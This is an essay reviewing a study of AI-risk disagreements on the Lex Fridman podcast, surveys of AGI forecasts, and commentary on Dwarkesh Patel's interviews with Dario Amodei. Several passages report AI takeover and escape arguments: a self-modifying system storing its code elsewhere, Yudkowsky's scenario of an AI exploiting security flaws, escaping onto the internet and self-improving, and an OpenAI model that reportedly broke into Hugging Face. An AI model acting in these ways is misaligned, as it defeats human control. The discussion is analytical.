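The paper's main example compares Yann LeCun with Yampolskiy. They appeared on separate episodes in 2024, when LeCun was still at Meta. (He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).)

LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them. He makes independent arguments about three dangers. He says superintelligence won't take over because it will arrive gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, and developers will add guardrails as they go. Many groups will also be building AI at once, so good systems can fight any that go rogue. He says AI won't give much help to people who want biological weapons, because they can already find the information and still lack the practical skill. And he expects AI propaganda to fail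 because everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks it like a spam filter.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the software would have to stay free of bugs for a century while changing itself and dealing with malicious people. In his view, mathematical checks can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store part of its code somewhere else. He adds that a mistake that caused extinction could not be corrected.

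The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as roots, which don't depend on any of the others. The roots are whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that nobody survives. In the models' analysis, the other four would disappear if the two men agreed on the first root. One of these four is about analogies. LeCun compares AI with the jet engine, which engineers made safe over decades of fine-tuning without any general theory of safety.

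The original interviews support much of this, but they cast doubt on the root about gradual growth. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy grants that "we may succeed and do good job with GPT-5, six, seven", and later that defenders can keep up for a while, though not indefinitely. He could therefore accept everything LeCun says about gradual progress and still reach his own conclusion. Under the paper's rule, two premises conflict only if they can't both be true, but AI could arrive gradually and also keep improving until it modifies itself. The two men seem to disagree about whether methods that control weaker systems will still work on much stronger ones. If so, the models misidentified the root, and the four disagreements they traced to it should be re-examined.

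The models also made mistakes with LeCun's side. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he responds directly to the idea that there is no second chance, calling it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. The models left this out of his chain and kept the gentler comparison with jet engines. They also credited him with Fridman's claim that people have no significant incentive to give AI a desire to dominate. LeCun replied that there are all kinds of incentives to make AI submissive, so he probably agreed, but this kind of error could easily present a host's suggestion as a guest's opinion. Other software has also misidentified speakers. In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024), a model used to identify hosts and guests labeled the actor Ryan Reynolds as a podcast host because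 he appears in a common advertisement.

A third problem is that the models can mislabel a claim's type. They recorded as a present fact LeCun's claim that "objective-driven" AI can have built-in guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans. But he was describing a design that he expected to take years to work properly, so his claim is closer to a forecast. He also conceded in the same answer that today's language models are not controllable, so his reassurance doesn't extend to the systems that most listeners were probably worried about.

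Koçak and colleagues say that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement isn't about values. That is surely right, but neither chain contains a value premise, stated or unstated. The team supplied the judgement about extinction themselves. Koçak and colleagues are also too hopeful in describing the three roots as researchable. Researchers can measure how quickly AI's abilities grow and test whether one AI system can contain another of similar strength, but they can't run an experiment on whether humanity would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

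### Where optimists and pessimists contradict each other

For extinction, jobs and human relationships, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker on the same topic. They first checked whether one person could believe both conclusions. On extinction, 82.0% of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, compared with 36.9% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 25.7% of 1,030 pairs on relationships.

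A host who sets an optimist about AI's effect on jobs against a pessimist may not get a real debate, because both guests can be right. For example, AI could free programmers for more creative work and also push down truck drivers' wages.

For the pairs that conflicted, the models identified the root disagreements and sorted them by type. If people were equally likely to dispute every type of premise, each type's share of the disagreements would match its share of the premises. The table compares these shares, in per cent.

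| Type of premise | Extinction: premises | Extinction: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots | Relationships: premises | Relationships: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | 38.6 | 19.0 | 33.8 | 7.5 | 34.2 | 6.9 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 | 18.9 | 47.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Cause | 28.6 | 40.1 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 24.0 | 42.3 |
| Definition | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| Value | 16.6 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

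Claims about causes are the largest source of disagreement about extinction. Forecasts account for far more of the disagreement than their number would suggest, and factual claims for much less, partly because speakers like to support their arguments with facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. The paper's summary says that the sides "rarely divide over current facts", but this is too strong, because nearly a fifth of the root disagreements are factual.

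The category of facts is also very broad. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told Fridman that AI systems designed to capture human intimacy are psychological and social weapons of mass destruction, and the models classified this as a present fact because of the sentence's form. Koçak and colleagues admit that such claims are facts "of a particular kind", but this admission weakens their contrast between facts and values, since a sentence like Harari's contains plenty of both.

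Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs are over forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman denied that robots were taking everyone's jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected job losses to be modest for five years and then to grow rapidly. Later events will resolve much of that disagreement. Altman and Dalio agree that jobs will disappear, but they differ over whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself. Events won't fully resolve their disagreement, because they also differ over values. Dalio thinks that a change that is good on average can still require an emergency plan for the people it harms.

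Dalio's interview came more than 300 episodes before Altman's, and long before ChatGPT. The analysis compares interviews recorded up to eight years apart, so some apparent disagreements may only reflect differences in what the speakers knew at the time.

Values matter more in the debate about relationships than in the other debates. The paper emphasizes this, describing the debate as one about what human connection is and whether an artificial version can count. Even so, causes are still the largest source of disagreement there, at 42.3%. Disagreements about values and definitions are more common than the premises would predict, but the difference isn't statistically significant, because there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. The pattern is plausible, and a larger collection of interviews might confirm it.

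The example for relationships also shows a weakness in comparing people who never met. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately. Huberman said that dating platforms were filling up with AI personas and that he values real human interaction. The paper observes that Huberman "does not contest" Kuyda's measurements and concludes that the two disagree only about values. But Huberman was talking about dating on a different episode, and nobody had shown him the measurements, which he might well have contested.

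### The reasons each side gives

The models then grouped the chains that rely on the same causal story, and the researchers arranged the groups under thirteen questions. For extinction, there are 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no room for people. Ten speakers said that technology is advancing faster than human wisdom and oversight, and ten said that AI will improve itself and escape control. The most common optimistic story, told by ten speakers, is that nobody can see a credible near-term path to superintelligence. Eight optimists said that the danger comes from people misusing AI, and five said that AI would have no drive to dominate because it didn't evolve.

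Koçak and colleagues reduce this to whether AI is something its makers design and can control or something that emerges and may surprise them. That distinction describes the most common pessimistic arguments well but fits the optimistic ones less well, because optimists have different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some are optimistic because they think superintelligence is far away. Others welcome it because it could protect humanity from nuclear war and engineered diseases. If superintelligence arrived next year, the first group would lose its reason for optimism, while the second would be pleased. One speaker counts as an optimist for arguing that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because something interesting would survive. The number of optimists is therefore a poor guide to how many guests would support any particular policy.

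The most common argument about jobs, made by seventeen speakers, is that AI takes over routine tasks and moves people up to more creative work or to directing the machines. Eight said that new jobs have always replaced the old ones. The pessimists reply that the gains will go to a few people, that institutions will adapt too slowly, or that history is no guide because AI can automate thinking too. On relationships, six speakers said that AI companions relieve loneliness, and five feared that they will replace human partners.

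The counts are small, and 29 of the 70 stories about extinction come from a single chain, including one claiming that sex robots will make men obsolete. The catalogue is useful as a list of arguments to consider, but policymakers shouldn't use it to judge how many people hold each view.

### Unspoken values, machine judges and a single show

If speakers often leave their values unsaid, a study of their words may underestimate how much values divide them. Koçak and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their models recover unstated values, and that a separate project reached a similar conclusion. In that project, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had experts with opposing views on AI risk argue with each other over months, and found that the experts differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about how the world works. The second reply is much stronger, because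 people who argue for months have many chances to bring up their values. The first depends on the models inferring values that speakers leave out, and they inferred none for LeCun or Yampolskiy.

The doctoral students didn't check the comparison stage, which produces the paper's main results. The evidence for that stage's accuracy is how often the models agreed with each other. On extinction, the DeepSeek and Claude models both found the same conflict 74% of the time, and they agreed on exactly which premises were in conflict 60% of the time. When both found a conflict, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time. This agreement is respectable for a difficult task, but many individual results could still be wrong.

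Models can also agree and be wrong. Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Listening Between the Lines*, found that existing language models have trouble detecting the subtle cues that tell human listeners how a podcast is framing its subject. Framing may be harder to detect than a premise, but a second model is a weak check on the first if both miss the same cues. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of 138 recorded conference talks, uses a similar check, with one model doing most of the analysis and three others reviewing it. Asking people to mark the disagreements in a few dozen pairs of full transcripts would show how much these shared errors matter.

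The analysis also doesn't judge whether any premise is true, as the researchers make clear. Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk can't be tested. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI system finds security flaws, gets out onto the internet and improves itself until it can kill everyone. The paper reports both claims without assessing them. Since then, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face has shown that AI can exploit security holes, so Yudkowsky was right about that step and at least part of his argument was testable. The break-in doesn't show that a system could then improve itself unobserved, which his conclusion also requires.

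All of this comes from one show, and a more combative host, or one with a narrower technical audience, might draw out different premises from the same guests. Litterer and colleagues found about 247,000 English-language podcasts with downloadable episodes from two months of 2020, though few of them would have been about AI. Repeating the analysis on other shows looks feasible. Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025), in *LOGOS*, have already run software that sorts text into themes on transcripts of *Behind the Tech with Kevin Scott*, although they were measuring how well the software worked, not what the guests believed.

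Fridman's choice of guests also affects how much disagreement the transcripts contain. He introduced Yampolskiy by saying that the engineers he talks to usually put the chance of AI killing everyone between 1% and 20%, and that it was important to hear from people who put it at 70% or far higher. This is sensible for a podcast, but it probably makes the guests look more divided over extinction than the engineers are.

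## How podcast guests compare with the wider field

Hosts rarely explain their choice of guests as clearly as Fridman did with Yampolskiy, and a listener who has heard a dozen AI researchers may assume that their views are typical of the field. Prominent guests' forecasts of AI progress seem to resemble those of staff at frontier laboratories, who expect much faster progress than a broad panel of experts does.

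### How somebody becomes a guest

The best evidence would be a record of whom the hosts invited and who declined. Without one, listeners have to rely on passing remarks by hosts and guests.

Fame helps people get invited onto podcasts, and the famous people in AI are often founders and chief executives. They have to raise money, which is easier when investors expect rapid progress. For this reason, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called their forecasts "a weak data point".

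Employers also limit who appears on podcasts. People at secretive companies were less likely to appear in Patel's three-guest episode. Researchers who have resigned can speak more freely, but they are probably more likely than those who stayed to think their old employer is doing something wrong. Listeners may hear least from employees who have concerns but stay in their jobs.

Guests with definite opinions also make better episodes. A host can question someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 for two hours, but may run out of questions for someone who says "I don't know, perhaps 2060". Hosts find guests among people they already know, as Patel did with Branwen. Some of these pressures favour confidence in the technology and others favour alarm, so a listener can't correct for them by adding ten years to every predicted date.

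### Twenty-five confidential interviews

Promising researchers anonymity can reduce the influence of audiences and employers on what they say. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) promised it to the 25 people interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. Field asked how people expected AI to speed up AI research, and whether they expected an "intelligence explosion", meaning recursive self-improvement that eventually no longer needs humans. Field also asked whether companies would release AI systems that can do research or keep them to themselves, how the risks compared with other AI risks, and whether any "red lines" should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

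Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier laboratories and four used to. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The paper describes them as leading researchers, though five were doctoral students. The team had invited 182 people, so about one in seven agreed. It found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. It also asked early participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but researchers who had never thought the subject worth a paper were still unlikely to be invited, and we can't tell from the study how many of them there are.

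Only Field read the transcripts and grouped recurring ideas into themes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have found the same themes. For the charts, Claude used the transcripts to classify each participant's position, and could answer "unsure".

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 transcripts the reason was that it would make every other danger worse, and in 17 that it would exceed people's ability to understand or control it. Only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people discussed limits on computing power and five discussed limits on data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from running experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. On Patel's show, Schulman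 made much the same point about judgement. In private, these researchers took the podcast guests' favourite subject seriously and raised familiar objections to it.

The counts in the paper's results section are safer to quote than its abstract, because the two don't always match. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced systems for internal use. In the results section, 20 participants gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six said that it depends. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six transcripts.

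Laboratory staff and academics differed most over the path from today's coding assistants to automated researchers. Most laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear route, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. All the laboratory staff interviewed said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement. One laboratory researcher said people at universities feel they can't discuss it, for fear of losing funding. A doctoral student agreed, saying that anyone who raises it there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

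Participants explained the gap in several ways. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched one objection after another turn out false. Others said that believers tend to leave universities for laboratories, and sceptics said that laboratories have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. The study can't separate these explanations, and its groups of seven and nine people are too small to measure the gap precisely.

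Anonymity lets people repeat office conversations, guess at their employer's commercial plans and admit to beliefs their colleagues would laugh at. Two researchers made remarks that a company press office would probably not want on a podcast. One, who worked at a laboratory, said "the FBI would raid them" if a company kept such a system to itself. The other, a former laboratory researcher, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, which would be a strong reason not to sell access.

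The quotations published from the anonymous interviews reveal no great secret. A current employee praised the company's leaders for discussing the danger openly, while a professor said that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". Public interviews may hide less than critics fear, or 50 minutes with a stranger may be too short to find out. Participants could also review their quotations before publication. Because the participants are anonymous, readers can't hold them to their predictions.

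The interviews are also more than a year old. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, and a year later OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Solving a math problem is different from inventing a new way to train AI, but some of the academics may now be less doubtful.

### What the recent surveys asked

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a much larger group every month. At its launch in 2025, it had more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their forecasting record is in geopolitics.

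The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year if that happens. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

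The median expert put the probability of AGI at 80% and, assuming it arrives, gave a 50% chance that it does so by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, but their median year was 2047. News reports that quote "2050" tend to leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. Someone who gave exactly the median expert's answers would think there was a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

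The question also asks panelists to predict what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as predicting what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed the answers to an earlier LEAP question with this feature. The organisers corrected both the post and the full report after readers pointed out the error.

The panel is moving slowly towards the view commonly heard on podcasts. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

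*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the method. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department between 9 and 12 August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an online panel that month and weighted the answers to match the population. Both groups saw eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and said when they expected AI to be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any business used it that way.

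The 91% figure comes from an internal poll of Anthropic staff, including people who don't do research, and the comparison is with the public rather than with AI researchers elsewhere. Employees of a company preparing to sell shares also have a financial reason to be hopeful. But the figure is so high that an Anthropic guest who predicts great discoveries within four years is almost certainly expressing a view that most colleagues share.

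Older surveys mainly show how quickly these numbers go out of date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI research, and the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed the public in August 2024, found experts much more enthusiastic than the public. In 2026, LEAP also found experts more positive, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

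### Which forecasts can be compared

The table sets forecasts by people heard on Patel's podcast beside the survey results.

| Who | Forecast | What has to exist | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | LEAP, for direction only |
| Patel, the host | By 2030 | Superintelligence, as above | LEAP, for direction only |
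| Erdil | Median 2040 | Full automation, which may include physical work | LEAP, loosely |
| Amodei, in 2023 | Two to three years | Something that "sounded a lot like AGI", in a critic's paraphrase | None |
| LEAP experts | Median 2050, if before 2100 | A commercial system that most panelists agree beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour | LEAP superforecasters |
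| LEAP superforecasters | Median 2047, if before 2100 | The same system | LEAP experts |
| Anthropic staff | 91% say by 2030 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | US adults |
| US adults | 39% say by 2030 | The same ability | Anthropic staff |

Some forecasts can be compared even though their definitions differ. Superintelligence is harder to build than the system LEAP describes, so anyone who expects it by 2030 must also expect the easier system by then. The cost limit and the need for panelists to agree might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Kokotajlo and Patel therefore do disagree with the median expert.

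Erdil also expects faster progress than the median of LEAP's expert panel, which is more surprising because he took the slower side in the debate with Kokotajlo. He gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The panel's median answers imply about the same chance of an easier milestone ten years later. The debate left out part of the range of informed opinion, since half of LEAP's experts expect that AGI, if it comes this century, will come after 2050.

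The Nobel figures can't be compared with LEAP's dates, because an AI could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be a poor accountant. An Anthropic employee could therefore agree with both 2030 for the discovery and 2050 for the accountant. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* makes a similar mistake. It treats "superintelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, and compares LEAP's dates with Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight", which gives no date. But it is right on the broader point that the AI leaders with the largest audiences expect faster progress than the panel.

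Some forecasters have moved to narrower definitions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the group behind Kokotajlo's 2027 scenario, predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This milestone is easier to check than AGI, but it concerns one occupation at one company, so a comparison table would need a separate row for it, with no comparable forecasts to include.

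The date of a recording matters too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks people who publish forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2025 only one of them moved to an earlier date, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. A guest interviewed in late 2025 may now expect AGI sooner than the interview suggests.

Takeover risk is harder to compare. Anthropic's survey covered abilities, adoption, autonomy, time saved and re-employment, while Field and colleagues asked how worried people were without asking for a probability. These results don't show whether the typical researcher's view is closer to Yampolskiy's or LeCun's.

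### Whether insiders know better

A guest from an AI lab could reply that the panel is behind. Lab staff use models before the public does, and they see how AI affects their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that output per person had risen in code, sales and contracts. Outside forecasters have also underestimated progress on some near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's test scores had outpaced most of the forecasters' predictions.

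Secret knowledge of better models is a strong explanation for disagreement about what the next model will do. It is a weaker explanation for the large gap in views about 2030, because Anthropic's staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI can do today. If such knowledge were the main cause, they should have disagreed about the present as well. They do differ in their experience of using AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Other workers may eventually see similar savings, or the difference may reflect how Anthropic has arranged its work around its own product.

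Inside knowledge also helps less with broader milestones. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many that AI researchers have never worked in. One laboratory researcher in the confidential interviews said that laboratories have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". An economist who studies how hospitals buy software may know more about some of the obstacles than someone who trains models. It seems reasonable to trust insiders more about coding and AI research over the next year or two, but to give their dates for the whole economy no special weight.

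Researchers could test how much of the disagreement comes from differences in information by showing insiders and outsiders the same evidence. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot by METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities. METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress in several hypothetical situations, but eighteen people are too few to settle much. Podcast hosts could easily add to the evidence by reading LEAP's definition to every guest and asking them to name a year.

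## How independent analysts take an interview apart

When a host forgets to clarify a definition, a commentator may do it in a post the next day, or even within hours. Commentators catch much that hosts let pass, but they also make mistakes. Because the transcripts are public, readers can check the critics as well as the guests.

### A post in the order of the conversation

Zvi Mowshowitz explains his format near the top of each post. The main bullet points follow the interview and give its key claims, and his comments sit indented beneath them. Quotation marks mean exact words, and everything else is paraphrase. He warns readers that he drops some points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also took his section titles from the transcript, which makes the original passages easy to find. (He quoted more and commented less than usual in that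 post, because he thought Christiano's warning mattered more than his own remarks.)

This layout lets readers reject a comment and still use the summary above it. But the summary has to be accurate, because many of them will never open the transcript.

Mowshowitz works from text because he finds listening slow. In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he told Labenz that he could follow detailed talk at only about 1.3 times normal speed, but could read a transcript at least twice as fast as that. He was writing more than 10,000 words a week, all of it himself because he found language models very bad at summarising his subjects. GPT-4 was the leading model then, so his habits may have changed.

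News stories about the same interviews are much shorter and focus on one remark. *Fortune* ran two such stories after Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) led with his warning that a company whose growth forecast is off by a year could go bankrupt. Three days later, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted struggling to balance safety with profits.

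Amodei did talk about commercial pressure, but he was answering a question about whether AI coding tools really make programmers faster. He argued that a company under so much pressure has no time for tools that only feel useful. The headline omits that question. Mowshowitz's post on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, includes the argument about coding tools but leaves out the remark about pressure, which many readers would have wanted to know about.

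### What the analysts look for

Analysts spend much of their effort working out what a speaker means by a word. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI could bring very rapid economic growth. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever didn't seem to have a specific rate in mind, and took him to mean anything well above the usual 2%. A listener who thought he meant 5% and one who thought he meant 50% could both have agreed with him.

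Analysts also separate what a guest expects from what he hopes. Sutskever expected several superintelligences to arrive at about the same time, but he only hoped that some kind of agreement would restrain them. Mowshowitz added that a deal between AI systems would probably not include people.

Analysts sometimes find that an argument lacks a step. Amodei said that once AI reaches the level he expects, it will solve robotics within another year or two. Mowshowitz thought this was obviously correct if the AI systems cooperate with people, but pointed out that nobody had shown they would.

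Checking a guest's earlier forecasts is harder than it sounds. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within three years, systems that were hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In the later interview, Patel told him he had been right, but said he felt let down because he had assumed that such a system could also do much of the world's office work, which was not part of the forecast. Mowshowitz thought the forecast was right in spirit but disagreed that it had come true, because he finds it very easy to tell an AI from a person. None of the three had run the hour-long test that the forecast described.

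A claim is normally more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei, whose company sells coding models, estimated that such models were speeding up AI development by 15% to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months before. Mowshowitz observed that such a small number was against Amodei's interests, but he rejected it anyway, partly because his own work had sped up by more than 500%.

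Both figures could be right, because they seem to measure different things. Amodei probably meant the pace of the whole enterprise, since he said "total factor speed up" while explaining why the company with the best coding model doesn't leave its rivals behind. Someone who becomes six times as fast at a fifth of a job finishes the whole job only 20% faster, because the other four-fifths take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in the same answer. Mowshowitz's estimate of his own speed is also weak evidence. In a study Patel brought up just before Amodei's answer, experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive.

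Mowshowitz complained that the interview contained "essentially no talk about alignment", the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend, but his own notes don't quite support him. In them, Patel asks what to do about misaligned AIs running loose, and Amodei points to alignment work and to classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The notes also cover a discussion of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. By this account, Patel didn't ask whether any of these methods would work on a system much more capable than today's. That is a serious omission in a conversation with the head of a company founded on safety, and Mowshowitz would have made a better case by criticizing it specifically.

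### Amodei on coding, computing power and profit

Patel spent much of *Dario Amodei* trying to reconcile Amodei's forecasts with his behaviour. Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a huge number of AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years.

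He began by defending his 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers, and that people had mistaken the forecast for a prediction that 90% of software engineers would lose their jobs. He then described a progression in which AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including testing and setting up the machines, and then all of those tasks. He said demand for engineers would fall by 90% only after that.

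Mowshowitz called the forecast "still clearly wrong", though less wrong than the view that AI coding would go nowhere. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, was much harsher. In *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*, he accused Amodei of making the same prediction again in January 2026 after it had failed. The critics have the stronger case. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, so it isn't enough that it came true at his own company. He is right that lines of code are a weak measure of progress, but he chose that measure for his forecast.

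Mowshowitz made a mistake of his own. His summary quotes Amodei as saying of Anthropic that "100% of today's SWE [software engineering] tasks are done by the models". Those words are in the transcript, but the summary is misleading because Amodei was describing a later point on his scale and didn't say that anyone had reached it.

Patel's best question was why Anthropic isn't buying every computer it can get if Amodei really expects a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to commit to the spending before it knew its revenue. If it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue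 came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion by the end of 2027.

Amodei insisted that Anthropic was still buying a lot of capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* compares Anthropic's reported plan for at least ten gigawatts over several years with the more than 30 gigawatts in partnerships that OpenAI announced in 2025. Amodei said that "some of the other companies" didn't seem to understand the risks they were taking. The Decoder's headline takes him to mean OpenAI, which is probably correct.

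Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that a company with too much computing power goes bankrupt only if it can't resell the excess at a good price. He granted that lenders and investors might not let Anthropic bet everything, but concluded that Amodei sounded more confident than his business decisions suggested.

Amodei's answer about the spending is sound. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, which he thought could take one, two or conceivably five more years. A company can believe its own forecast and still refuse to spend an amount that would bankrupt it if the forecast were a year late. Reselling what it had bought wouldn't prevent that, since the likely buyers are other AI companies, which would probably be short of revenue for the same reason.

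Mowshowitz is more persuasive about the delay itself. Amodei's main example was medicine, where a new drug has to be tested, manufactured and approved, and even the COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach people. That explains why diseases would persist for some years after the geniuses arrive, but not why a huge number of Nobel-level minds would struggle to make money from software or finance.

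Patel also offered a "hot take" on the delay. He said people blame slow adoption, or "diffusion", when the real problem is that the models can't do the job. He argued that companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring is a nuisance, and that an AI that could do the same work would be easier to take on. Amodei replied that his sales staff see large firms having to get a new tool past their lawyers and security reviewers, and then explain it to thousands of developers, however good the tool is. Mowshowitz said he had hardly ever disagreed with Patel so much. He asked whether people would keep finding new uses for the current models if nobody ever built a better one. They surely would, so adoption is a real obstacle. But Patel got a useful concession when Amodei said he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI".

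#### The same passage, read two ways

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was buying too little data-centre capacity given its beliefs. Zitron read Amodei's remarks about data centres and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the company couldn't afford what it had already promised to buy. Amodei had said that misjudging demand by a couple of years could be "ruinous", and gave this as his reason for restraint. Zitron agreed about the danger but treated the remark as an admission of recklessness, and predicted that Anthropic would be unable to pay its bills.

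Zitron's larger charge is that Amodei times his forecasts to help Anthropic raise money. He notes that in February 2025 Amodei told *Hard Fork* there was a 70% to 80% chance of AI systems much smarter than people by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion three days later. Amodei does have an incentive to do this, but the timing proves little, because Anthropic raised money so often and Amodei talked so much that some forecasts would come just before a funding round by chance. In the statements Zitron collects from October 2024 to February 2025, Amodei's dates for very powerful AI stay at about 2026 or 2027. He doesn't seem to adjust them for each round, though he could be exaggerating all the time.

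Mowshowitz and Zitron also disagree about profit. Amodei likes to explain AI companies' losses with an invented example. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and gets $300 million in revenue from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion training the next model. The company loses $700 million that year, even though the 2023 model made a profit of $200 million. Mowshowitz found this easy to follow and thought Patel, for once, hadn't prepared for a central topic. Zitron replied that a company is profitable when it takes in more than it spends. He also quoted Amodei's statement to Patel that a company that stopped training new models would lose its customers.

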